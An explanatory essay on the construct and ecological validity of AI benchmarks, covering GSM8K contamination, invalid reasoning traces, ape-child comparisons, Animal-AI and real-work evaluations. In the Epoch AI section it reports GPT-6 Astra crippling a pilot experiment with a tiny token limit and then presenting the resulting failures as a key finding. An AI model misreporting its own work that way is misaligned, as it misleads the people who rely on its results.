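# Ecological validity of AI benchmarks for cognitive abilities, and how to know what they measure

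## From a test score to a claim about an ability

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Some benchmarks cover a concrete job, such as sorting spam from ordinary mail. Others are named after mental abilities, such as reasoning, abstraction or understanding other minds. Their scores are harder to interpret because nobody can observe an ability directly. Psychologists call a trait that they infer from behaviour a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which test results hold in the environment the claim is about, though the term also has an older technical sense.

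The problem can be illustrated with GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It is no longer hard for the best models, which scored above 95 percent by mid-2024, and some developers have since left it out of their announcements. It is still a useful example because researchers have examined it in many ways.

### How a model is made and how it takes a test

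Most of the systems in question are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting system can continue almost any text, including an exam question. Any school mathematics it can do at this stage comes from predicting documents in which people do school mathematics, without anyone having to teach it the subject.

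Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the attempts that earn a reward become more probable. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, the reward often depends on the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from published training recipes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers in the right format, and Kimi K1.5 largely for correct answers. Neither recipe scored the intermediate steps. This training gives a model a great deal of practice at something very like taking a benchmark.

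The test is a short computer routine. In the GSM8K test that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains five solved problems followed by a new one. The model then generates its solution token by token. At a temperature setting of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, but at higher settings it draws at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A script then compares the last number in the solution with the answer key, and the score is the percentage of matches. Some set-ups also give the model tools, such as a calculator.

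Small decisions in this routine change the score. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on a solution's length from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the default cut some models off in mid-calculation. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the problems when trained to write out its steps before answering, but 5.2 percent when trained to give only the answer. In another test, a model of that size wrote a hundred solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. Together they slightly outperformed a single model with 175 billion parameters. A GSM8K score therefore depends on both the model and the procedure, and comparing two scores makes sense only when the procedures match.

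### Four links, and where they break

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 445 benchmarks, divides the path from ability to conclusion into four parts. For GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, the metric is an exact match with the answer key, and the claim is whatever someone concludes about a model's reasoning. In a sample item in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to work out how many she sells altogether, which is 72.

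Solving a GSM8K problem takes more than reasoning, the construct it is used to measure. Cobbe and colleagues located the difficulty in both interpreting the question and working through the steps. A solver also needs some everyday facts, like the number of days in a week, and correct arithmetic. Early models made arithmetic errors so often that Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator. A wrong answer does not show which of these was missing. The task also leaves out much of reasoning. The problems take two to eight steps with the four basic operations, and none requires weighing doubtful evidence. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems, but want more clarity when it is interpreted as measuring logical reasoning.

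Even when a task is well chosen, some of its test items are faulty. Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve one another's problems, then fixed or discarded those that produced disagreement. When they repeated the check on a smaller subset, 1.7 percent of the problems were still in dispute. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) later reported more errors in the same test, including an item that has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Vendrow and colleagues put the error rate at 5 percent, but they threw out 26 of the 300 items they checked, which is about 9 percent. When models score around 95 percent, some of their remaining misses are real failures and others are mistakes in the test, so a gap of a point or two between leading models means very little.

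Exact matching counts a correct answer as wrong if the model puts it in an unexpected format, although Zhang and colleagues extracted such answers by hand for a subset of models and saw no major change in their findings. It also gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number through flawed steps, because it checks only the final number. This second error matters more for a claim about reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues noted that such solutions occur, and Puduppully and colleagues measured how often. They used iGSM, a synthetic relative of GSM8K in which a program can check every step, and trained small models of 124 million parameters on valid solutions only. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid steps. Models trained on solutions belonging to other problems got 82 percent of the problems of familiar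 length right, most of them short ones, but never wrote a valid solution. These are tiny models in an artificial setting, and invalid written steps do not prove that no useful computation took place inside the model.

The best-known hazard in moving from a test score to a claim about an ability is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. To estimate its effect, Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems from human writers and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer. People could hardly tell the two sets apart. Asked to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new set. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's items tended to show larger drops, as would be expected if they had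 partly memorised those items. Memorisation inflated some scores but did not account for most of them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, a small model with a 6 percent drop, still solved more than half of the new problems.

### What stands behind a score on a human test

Tests of human ability involve the same four links, and psychologists have developed several ways to support them. One is a theory of the ability. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), cognitive scientists hold that people solve word problems by turning the story into a mental model of the situation, selecting a plan, and carrying out the computation. Such a theory helps test writers choose items and gives them some idea of which errors to expect.

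A human test also has a defined population, the people it is intended for, and norms, which record how a representative sample of that population performed. In an example from Cermak (1989), an examiner compares a child's result on the Bayley Scales, a test of infant development, with the results of the babies in the original sample. According to the test publisher Pearson, a percentile rank of 30 means that 70 percent of the sample scored higher. The rank would mean nothing without the sample, so the American professional standards on testing, quoted in the course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require norms to refer to clearly described populations.

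Researchers also study what the scores predict. As Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe it, an investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two.

AI benchmarks usually lack most of this. GSM8K came with a short description of its purpose and no theory of how reading, planning and calculation combine. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, but that is an expectation, not a norm. Zhang and colleagues timed 14 people, who each solved about four GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, but only to check that their own new problems were no harder than GSM8K's. The population for an AI test is also unclear. Models from one developer often share data and design, new versions appear all the time, and a ranking of existing models is not a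 norm in the psychologist's sense. The GSM8K paper also included no study of what a high score predicts outside the test.

### Content, criterion, convergent and discriminant validity

Suppose a company wants a model to check its invoices and chooses the one with the highest GSM8K score because it assumes that model is the best at reasoning about quantities. Psychologists have names for the kinds of evidence that could fill the gaps in this inference.

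*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items represent all the important aspects of the construct. GSM8K covers school word problems well, but it covers general quantitative reasoning less well, since that includes noticing that an invoice lacks a figure. *Criterion validity* is how well a score agrees with an outcome that matters outside the test. GSM8K would have it here if models with higher scores made fewer mistakes on the company's invoices.

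A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work differently. The company could check whether the models that do well on GSM8K are also good at finding the faulty line in somebody else's calculation. A test has *discriminant validity* if its results don't agree too closely with measures of something else. If a plain reading test ranks the models in the same order as GSM8K, the company may have chosen a model for its reading ability rather than its mathematical ability.

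Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explain why the last two belong together. They call every test a "trait-method unit" because part of the variation in scores comes from the trait and part from the way of measuring it. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936, where scores depended more on the kind of exercise than on the trait the test was named for. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but the comprehension part correlated at .48, and the vocabulary part at .47, with the corresponding parts of a test of general mental alertness.

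### One score, several explanations

A model can score 80 percent on GSM8K for different reasons. It may reason well about quantities. It may have another ability that is enough for these items, such as familiarity with one type of problem. Or the score may be partly due to a feature of the test, such as leaked items or a convenient answer format.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results, naively by their own account, that a model without a verifier would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80 percent of the GSM8K problems after training on the benchmark's training set. *TinyGSM* (2023) reached 81.5 percent with two models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one that wrote solutions and a verifier that chose among them. Part of the gain came from the verifier and part from training on synthetic problems, which a language model produced when prompted for ten new problems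 similar to a given one. The model that wrote the solutions did learn to solve school problems that were new to it, but the score does not show whether it learned to reason in any wider sense.

Researchers try to separate the explanations by altering the items. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K items and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. On the original items, 21 of 25 models scored towards the high end of their range across the variants, or above it. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results to support the view that the models reproduce patterns from their training data and do not reason.

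The first of these results has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models with a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each template, and found a significant change in only 8. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the drop may have come from arithmetic. Controlling for number size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

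Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant clause, which does cause a real failure, though what that failure means is debatable. Qu and Gomes rebuilt that part of the test and looked inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They traced its computation through four stages: the model drops the details of the story, plans the operations, puts in the numbers and computes. The extra clause disrupted the planning stage, and changing the strength of a small group of the network's components recovered about half of the lost answers. This evidence suggests that the model has an orderly procedure for word problems, but one with a weak point, so neither "it reasons" nor "it only matches patterns" describes it well. In November 2026, half a year after the statistical re-evaluation, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still gave the simpler explanation,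 citing lower scores on GSM-Symbolic as a sign that models had memorised part of GSM8K.

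## What ecological validity means for a machine

A company that wants a model to check its invoices might distrust GSM8K, because school word problems don't resemble invoices, and ask for a test with more ecological validity. Psychologists could understand that request in three ways. The term originally meant the correlation between a cue and the thing it signals. Most researchers now use it to mean that a test resembles everyday life, or that its results hold there. In disputes about animal minds, it also means that a test is fair to the subject because it suits the subject's senses, motives and history.

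### Brunswik's correlation

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. In his view, an organism has to infer distant objects from fallible cues, such as the pattern of light on the retina. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, explain that Brunswik's ecological validity was the correlation between a cue and the object it signals. It described the organism's environment, not the quality of an experiment.

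Invoices have cues too. Suppose that out of 1,000 invoices 50 contain an error, 100 lack an order number, and 40 have both faults. The correlation between two yes-or-no properties is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a is the number of invoices with both the cue and an error (40), b the number with the cue alone (60), c the number with an error alone (10) and d the number with neither (890). The result is about .54, so a missing order number is a useful but imperfect sign of an error. Now imagine a test designer who takes a batch of invoices and alters a figure in half of them at random. The correlation drops to about zero, and a model that has sensibly learned to use the cue gains nothing from it. Another designer might make all the faulty invoices from a template that happens to lack an order number, and the correct ones from a template that has it. The correlation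 is then 1, and a model can get every item right without adding up a single column.

GSM8K seems to contain a cue of this kind. Most numbers in its stories are needed for the calculation, so a number's presence is a good reason to use it. Mirzadeh and colleagues weakened this cue by adding irrelevant clauses to GSM8K items, which may partly explain why accuracy fell. The cue is much less reliable on a real invoice, which also contains dates, telephone numbers and account numbers.

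Brunswik also proposed a remedy, *representative design*. As Hammond (1998) explains in *Representative Design*, researchers may generalise only to the kinds of people and circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists already accepted this for the subjects they recruited. But to study how well we judge other people's characters, they would recruit hundreds of subjects and have them all judge the same person. Such a study supports a conclusion about many judges but only one person judged. Brunswik called it a double standard to sample the judges but not the people they judged.

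Brunswik made the same point with rats in 1939. In the mazes used at the time, one path always led to food and the other never did, whereas in nature a path leads to food only with some probability. He made the reward uncertain, showed that this affected learning, and identified a threshold for the effect, but he did not persuade the leading learning theorists.

Experimental psychologists have raised two main objections to representative design. The first is that nobody can sample situations. Hammond thought that recordings and simulations were making this easier, since a researcher can, for example, replay radar images to weather forecasters. The second is that an experimenter who only wants to test a hypothesis has no need to generalise, and Hammond saw an impasse here. This second objection partly holds for AI. A researcher who adds an irrelevant clause to see where a model's procedure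 breaks is studying a mechanism, so the item need not be typical of anything. But the objection does not apply to a score that is supposed to support a general claim about reasoning. People wrote GSM8K's problems for the benchmark rather than drawing them from a defined range of situations in which reasoning about quantities matters, and writing more of them would not make them a sample of such a range.

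### Resembling everyday life and predicting it

According to Hammond, someone began using *ecological validity* in the early 1970s to mean the hope that results would hold outside the laboratory, and others adopted the usage. Hammond considered this a corruption of the term. It was also ironic, because psychologists who disparaged representative design were now asking for something similar under another name. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats the change of meaning as a normal result of later debate. For AI, the newer sense is more useful because people who rely on a benchmark want to know whether the result holds elsewhere. Brunswik's correlation can be called *cue validity* to avoid confusion.

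The newer sense still combines two ideas, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis separated in a 2004 review of memory research. Representativeness is, roughly, how closely a test resembles everyday life, and generalizability is whether its results carry over to everyday life. Clinical neuropsychologists have pursued both. To find out whether a patient can still shop alone, a clinician may build a virtual supermarket, which makes the test look like shopping. The clinician may also keep an abstract test and correlate its results with observations of patients' daily lives. The second method checks criterion validity, with everyday life as the criterion. Resemblance is a reason to expect a result to carry over, but only a comparison with outcomes can confirm that it does, and for AI that requires field evidence.

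In 2001 the psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed judging ecological validity on at least three dimensions: the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. A benchmark can be realistic on one dimension but not another. For example, it may use real invoices but require the model to pick one of four answers, which clerks don't normally do, and leave out the emails and earlier invoices that a clerk would consult. Critics can use Schmuckler's dimensions to specify which part of a test is unrealistic.

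Holleman and colleagues doubt that this goes far enough, because researchers usually rate the dimensions by how natural or complex they are and have no agreed measure of either. They recall a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike timed how long hungry cats took to escape from boxes that opened when a cat pushed a latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had found no concrete fault with the boxes and "simply names them unnatural". Complexity is just as hard to define. A Gabor patch, a blurred striped disc used in vision research, is simple to a specialist who knows its formula but an odd, zebra-like circle to a volunteer in a brain scanner.

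They conclude that "real life" means nothing until someone names the situation. In their own field, the study of how people attend to one another, they prefer findings about people baking a cake together or sitting in a waiting room to findings about "real-world" attention. Naming the situation helps, but no test can copy everything in an office. The test's designer needs a theory of the task to decide that the quality of the scans matters and the colour of the walls doesn't. Hammond likewise argued that a researcher needs a theory of rat environments before sampling mazes.

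### Fairness to the subject: apes and children

The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used the term in yet another way, calling a study ecologically valid if its subjects experienced the environment that the investigator supposed they did. A strange laboratory room makes small children anxious and less sociable, so it is a good place to study how they react to strangeness but a poor place to study how they behave at home. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* makes a related point using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the environment as a subject experiences it, which may differ between two subjects in the same place.

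The subject's point of view is central to a long dispute about apes and children. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) summarises the usual finding that apes and toddlers do about equally well on physical problems, but that toddlers are better at sharing attention, cooperating and working out what others think. Many researchers have concluded that humans evolved special social abilities.

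Boesch objected in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007) that the children and apes had not taken the same test. The children lived in families and the apes in captivity. Children usually met an experimenter of their own species in the same room, often with a parent beside them, while apes usually met a human through bars or a screen and had to handle human objects. Boesch counted 23 direct comparisons of the two species. Of the 16 that put only the apes behind a barrier, 13 reported that humans were superior, as did 1 of the other 7. The results favoured humans in all 10 studies with both a barrier for the apes and a parent for the children, and in none of the 5 with neither.

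The count is a correlation across studies that also differed in subject matter. Some were about visual search and others about communication, so the barrier may not explain the difference. Boesch's point about the experimenter's species is stronger, because changing the species changes what the test measures. A chimpanzee that fails to work out what a human knows may still be able to work out what another chimpanzee knows.

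In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, Tomasello and Call (2008) replied that experimenters control for most of these differences. They also saw no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, or that very young Western middle-class children differ from other children in basic abilities. The test battery results give them some support. If cages simply made apes perform badly, the apes should have fallen behind on physical problems too. A critic can answer that a barrier, or a lack of practice with human gestures, hurts performance most on tasks that depend on communicating with a human.

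In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) examined nine comparisons of apes and children in which the children did better. In all nine, the groups differed in testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment and procedure, and in eight they also differed in age. One of the nine tested whether subjects would gesture towards something out of reach without first walking up to it. About half of the one-year-old children did, and none of the apes did. But the children sat less than 2 metres from a toy, while the apes were 6 metres from the food. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances like the children's, about half of them signalled from where they were. The two studies also differed in other ways, so distance alone may not explain the original gap, but the gap is no longer good evidence of a uniquely human ability.

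Both sides also cite apes that grew up among people. Tomasello and Call mention these apes' superior skills as a sign that captivity does not hold apes back, while Leavens and colleagues treat the same skills as a sign that upbringing explains much of the gap between apes and children. In one study, apes and children had to follow a pointing finger to a hidden object. The apes' average fell below the children's, but the two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children. Two animals are too few to settle the question, but they do show that an average over subjects with very different histories is a poor estimate of what a species can do. Leavens and colleagues leave open whether a properly matched study might still find a difference.

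An animal's motives and body also affect how it performs on a test. Apes mostly failed the many early experiments that required them to cooperate with a human. According to Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, researchers have since learned that apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others and use this understanding when they compete. One task in the primate test battery required lemurs to shake a tube or push a stick into it after a human had shown them how. *The lemur baseline* suggests that this may have been too difficult for species with limited dexterity, regardless of what they had learned from the demonstration.

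### One benchmark, three verdicts

Suppose the company builds its own benchmark from 200 real invoices. The model has to work in the clerks' accounting program, reading scans from screenshots and clicking through menus. The test closely resembles office work on Schmuckler's dimensions. The model scores 40 percent, and most of its failures come from clicking the wrong field.

If the company plans to install the model in this program, the low score is a useful warning, and it would be odd to call the test unfair. But Boesch's objection about the apes applies if someone concludes from the score that the model cannot reason about quantities. The model may have found the error but failed to enter it, in which case part of the score reflects an auxiliary demand, something the task requires that is not part of the ability in question. The company can check this by giving the same model the same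 invoices as text.

A second version of the benchmark might suit the model very well. It consists of 100 neatly typed invoices, half of them faulty, and the model has a calculator and plenty of room to write out its steps. It catches 45 of the 50 faulty invoices, wrongly flags 2 of the 50 correct ones, and scores 93 percent. In the company's actual post, only 50 invoices in 1,000 are faulty. At the same rates, the model would again catch 45 of them, but it would also flag 38 of the 950 correct ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. Even this assumes that the model is as accurate on crumpled scans as on typed text. If models differ at work mainly in how well they read bad scans, a typed test doesn't measure that difference, and its ranking may not predict which models do better at work.

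Cue validity can fail in either version. The first benchmark uses genuine invoices, but if its designers planted the errors at random, a missing order number would no longer be correlated with errors as it is in the office. Someone who calls a benchmark ecologically valid may be right about only one of three things: the look of the items, the fairness of the format, or the correlations in the data.

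### The Animal-AI Environment

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) set out to build tests that suit artificial agents roughly as a good animal experiment suits an animal. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, they complained that developers usually test game-playing agents on the games the agents trained on, or slight variations of them, so an agent can succeed without any understanding. They offered a simulated laboratory for experiments from animal cognition research.

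*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version. The agent moves around a walled arena with simulated gravity and friction. It gains reward by touching green spheres, which stand in for food, and loses reward in zones that stand in for electric shocks. It also loses a little reward at every time step, to imitate the hunger that makes a laboratory animal hurry. Its input can be images or simple "rays" that detect the type and distance of objects ahead. A set of 900 tasks covers ten levels, from fetching food in the open to remembering where it rolled out of sight and using a block to get at it.

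The organisers of a 2019 competition kept these tasks hidden until the developers had finished their agents. Children aged 6 to 10 later did significantly better than the best of these agents. The two leading agents beat the children at fetching food and roughly matched them on the level about preferences, but tasks involving hidden objects, quantities and causal reasoning were hard for children and agents alike. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the competition's results disappointing. Voudouris and colleagues then trained two well-known learning algorithms on one variant of every task. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th of 64 in the competition, and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random.

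Still, the project let researchers control a subject's history exactly, which they can hardly do with apes. In one experiment, the agent had to press a button to release food. Some agents practised only the full task. Others had the same amount of practice but started directly in front of the button and moved further away in stages. Dreamer-v3 learned under both regimes and did significantly better after the staged training. PPO never learned to press the button without staged training, and with it solved some set-ups, though not reliably more often than chance. The same algorithm can therefore pass or fail depending on how it was trained.

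However, the arena is fair only to a certain kind of agent. Its designers gave the agents something like eyes and hunger, so tests with hidden food make sense for them. Their comparison with people is still uneven, because a human player sees a picture of 1,200 by 800 pixels, while Dreamer-v3 and PPO received 64 by 64. Language models fit the arena less well. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put language models of that time in control of an agent there and found that children outperformed them. It calls the experiments ecologically valid because they come directly from cognitive science. That origin helps with comparisons between species, but it does not make the test suitable for a system whose experience consists mostly of text. A low score could come from weak physical common sense or from trouble steering a body. Nobody sampled the tasks from the settings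 where people use language models, so a buyer cannot infer from the tasks' origin in cognitive science how a model will perform there.

### Does an AI system have a natural environment?

When the question is whether results carry over beyond the test, the ecological validity of an AI benchmark can only be relative to a stated use. The same is true of tests for animals, even though animals have natural habitats. A chimpanzee born in a zoo has never seen a forest, and a test of how it copes with zoo life need not resemble one. Brunswik required researchers to name the target environment for people and rats too.

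A stated use also has to be specific, and "office work" is hardly clearer than "real life". The invoice example depended on the share of faulty documents, the state of the scans and the program in which the model had to work, all of which would differ at another company. The claim that a model "can reason" doesn't specify a use. Its defenders can support it with tasks sampled from several named uses or with other evidence about the construct, but calling one realistic-looking test ecologically valid is not enough.

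Fairness to the subject depends on facts about the system rather than on its intended use. A model's ability to read a scan, its practice with a mouse and what its training rewarded are the same whether the company wants it to check invoices or write letters. Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that even the standard lists of human abilities don't transfer directly to AI. Two abilities may count as one in people only because they happen to occur together in our species. A test that suits people may depend on such a pairing, and we can't tell from the intended use whether the machine shares it.

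An AI system also has, in a sense, an environment of its own. For an agent trained only in the Animal-AI arena, that environment is the arena, and researchers know its rules completely. For a language model, it is the training text and the post-training tasks, which are harder to describe but just as much a part of the model's history. Brunswik's correlation can therefore take two values for the same cue, one in the training material and one where people use the model. For example, a model trained on thousands of school problems may learn that every number matters, which is true of those problems but can lead to errors on an invoice, where some numbers are irrelevant to the question.

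## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

Comparing test scores with outcomes outside the test is expensive because it requires patients, programmers or clients, and people to judge the results. Few benchmarks contain complete real tasks. Existing studies show that scores often overstate how well a model will do in use, but that models with higher scores usually do better work, at least when the scores are far apart.

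### Medical advice with and without a user

Language models do very well on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is a randomised study of whether ordinary people get good medical advice from these models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

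The 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

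Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose correctly about as often as the people who consulted the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

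In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7 percent of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0 percent with Llama 3 and 73.2 percent with Command R+. So on average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the user had a correct suggestion to accept or reject. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made errors. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

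The rest of the loss, at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Two tests without real participants predicted these results poorly. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on the matching scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20. In the second, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition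 in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated users' results on a scenario predicted real participants' choice of action only weakly, and did not predict the conditions real participants named.

The participants were not ill, the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The study also can't show whether models with better exam scores help people more, because it tested only three models and its correlations compare scenarios rather than models. It does show that the exam leaves out part of the job. An exam question gives the relevant symptoms, whereas a patient doesn't know which symptoms matter. The high scores are good evidence of medical knowledge, but advising the public also requires getting information out of people and making the right answer stand out.

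### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model by the share of requirements it meets from a list that Epoch would apply to a human employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

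Two models with nearly equal index scores performed equally well on Epoch's work tasks in one round, but a similarly matched pair differed widely in the next. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round, which covered six models and 11 tasks, with 65 percent each. Lee gives their index scores as 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a month later. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two roughly tie on the index, but that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

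No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task in November. An example of what goes wrong comes from the October round, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set those models' token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The 17-point gap is less reliable than it looks because one task can move an average over 11 tasks by up to nine points. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. That makes sense for a test meant to track what models still can't do, but it means the average doesn't estimate how much of Epoch's work a model could take over.

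The ranking of models can also reverse when the kind of work changes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but call it bad at software engineering. Lee found a similar split in the previous generation, where GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Two models with the same overall score may have opposite strengths, so a buyer needs to know which strengths the job requires.

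### Paid freelance projects

Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to this than most benchmarks. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the job categories of Upwork, an online freelancing marketplace, and bought past projects from people who had done such work. After checking them and adding some from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

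An AI agent, a model that can use software over many steps, gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. The researchers left out projects that require contact with the client, teamwork or a long wait for results.

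In October 2025, the best of six agents succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Of the agents' deliverables, 45.6 percent were of poor quality, 35.7 percent were incomplete and 17.6 percent included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Scores have since risen quickly. The July 2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the top score at that time as 16.1 percent. The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

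| Date | Best system | Projects completed | OpenAI model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |

Better models only partly explain the rise. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. As with GSM8K, the score depends on both the model and the procedure.

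A month before the Remote Labor Index appeared, OpenAI published much better results for AI models on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built it with help from professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 did as well as or better than human experts in 47.6 percent of blind comparisons on 220 tasks, with GPT-5 a close second. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. Both tests use economically valuable work and human judges, but GDPval consists mainly of written and administrative tasks common to many professions, while many of the freelance projects require design software, sound or video.

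How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In the July round, agents did not succeed less often on jobs that had taken humans longer. They finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A company that gives short jobs to AI and long ones to its staff may therefore divide the work badly.

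### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source software projects. For each issue, a model writes a code change, and automated tests check whether it works. In an actual project, a programmer submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it.

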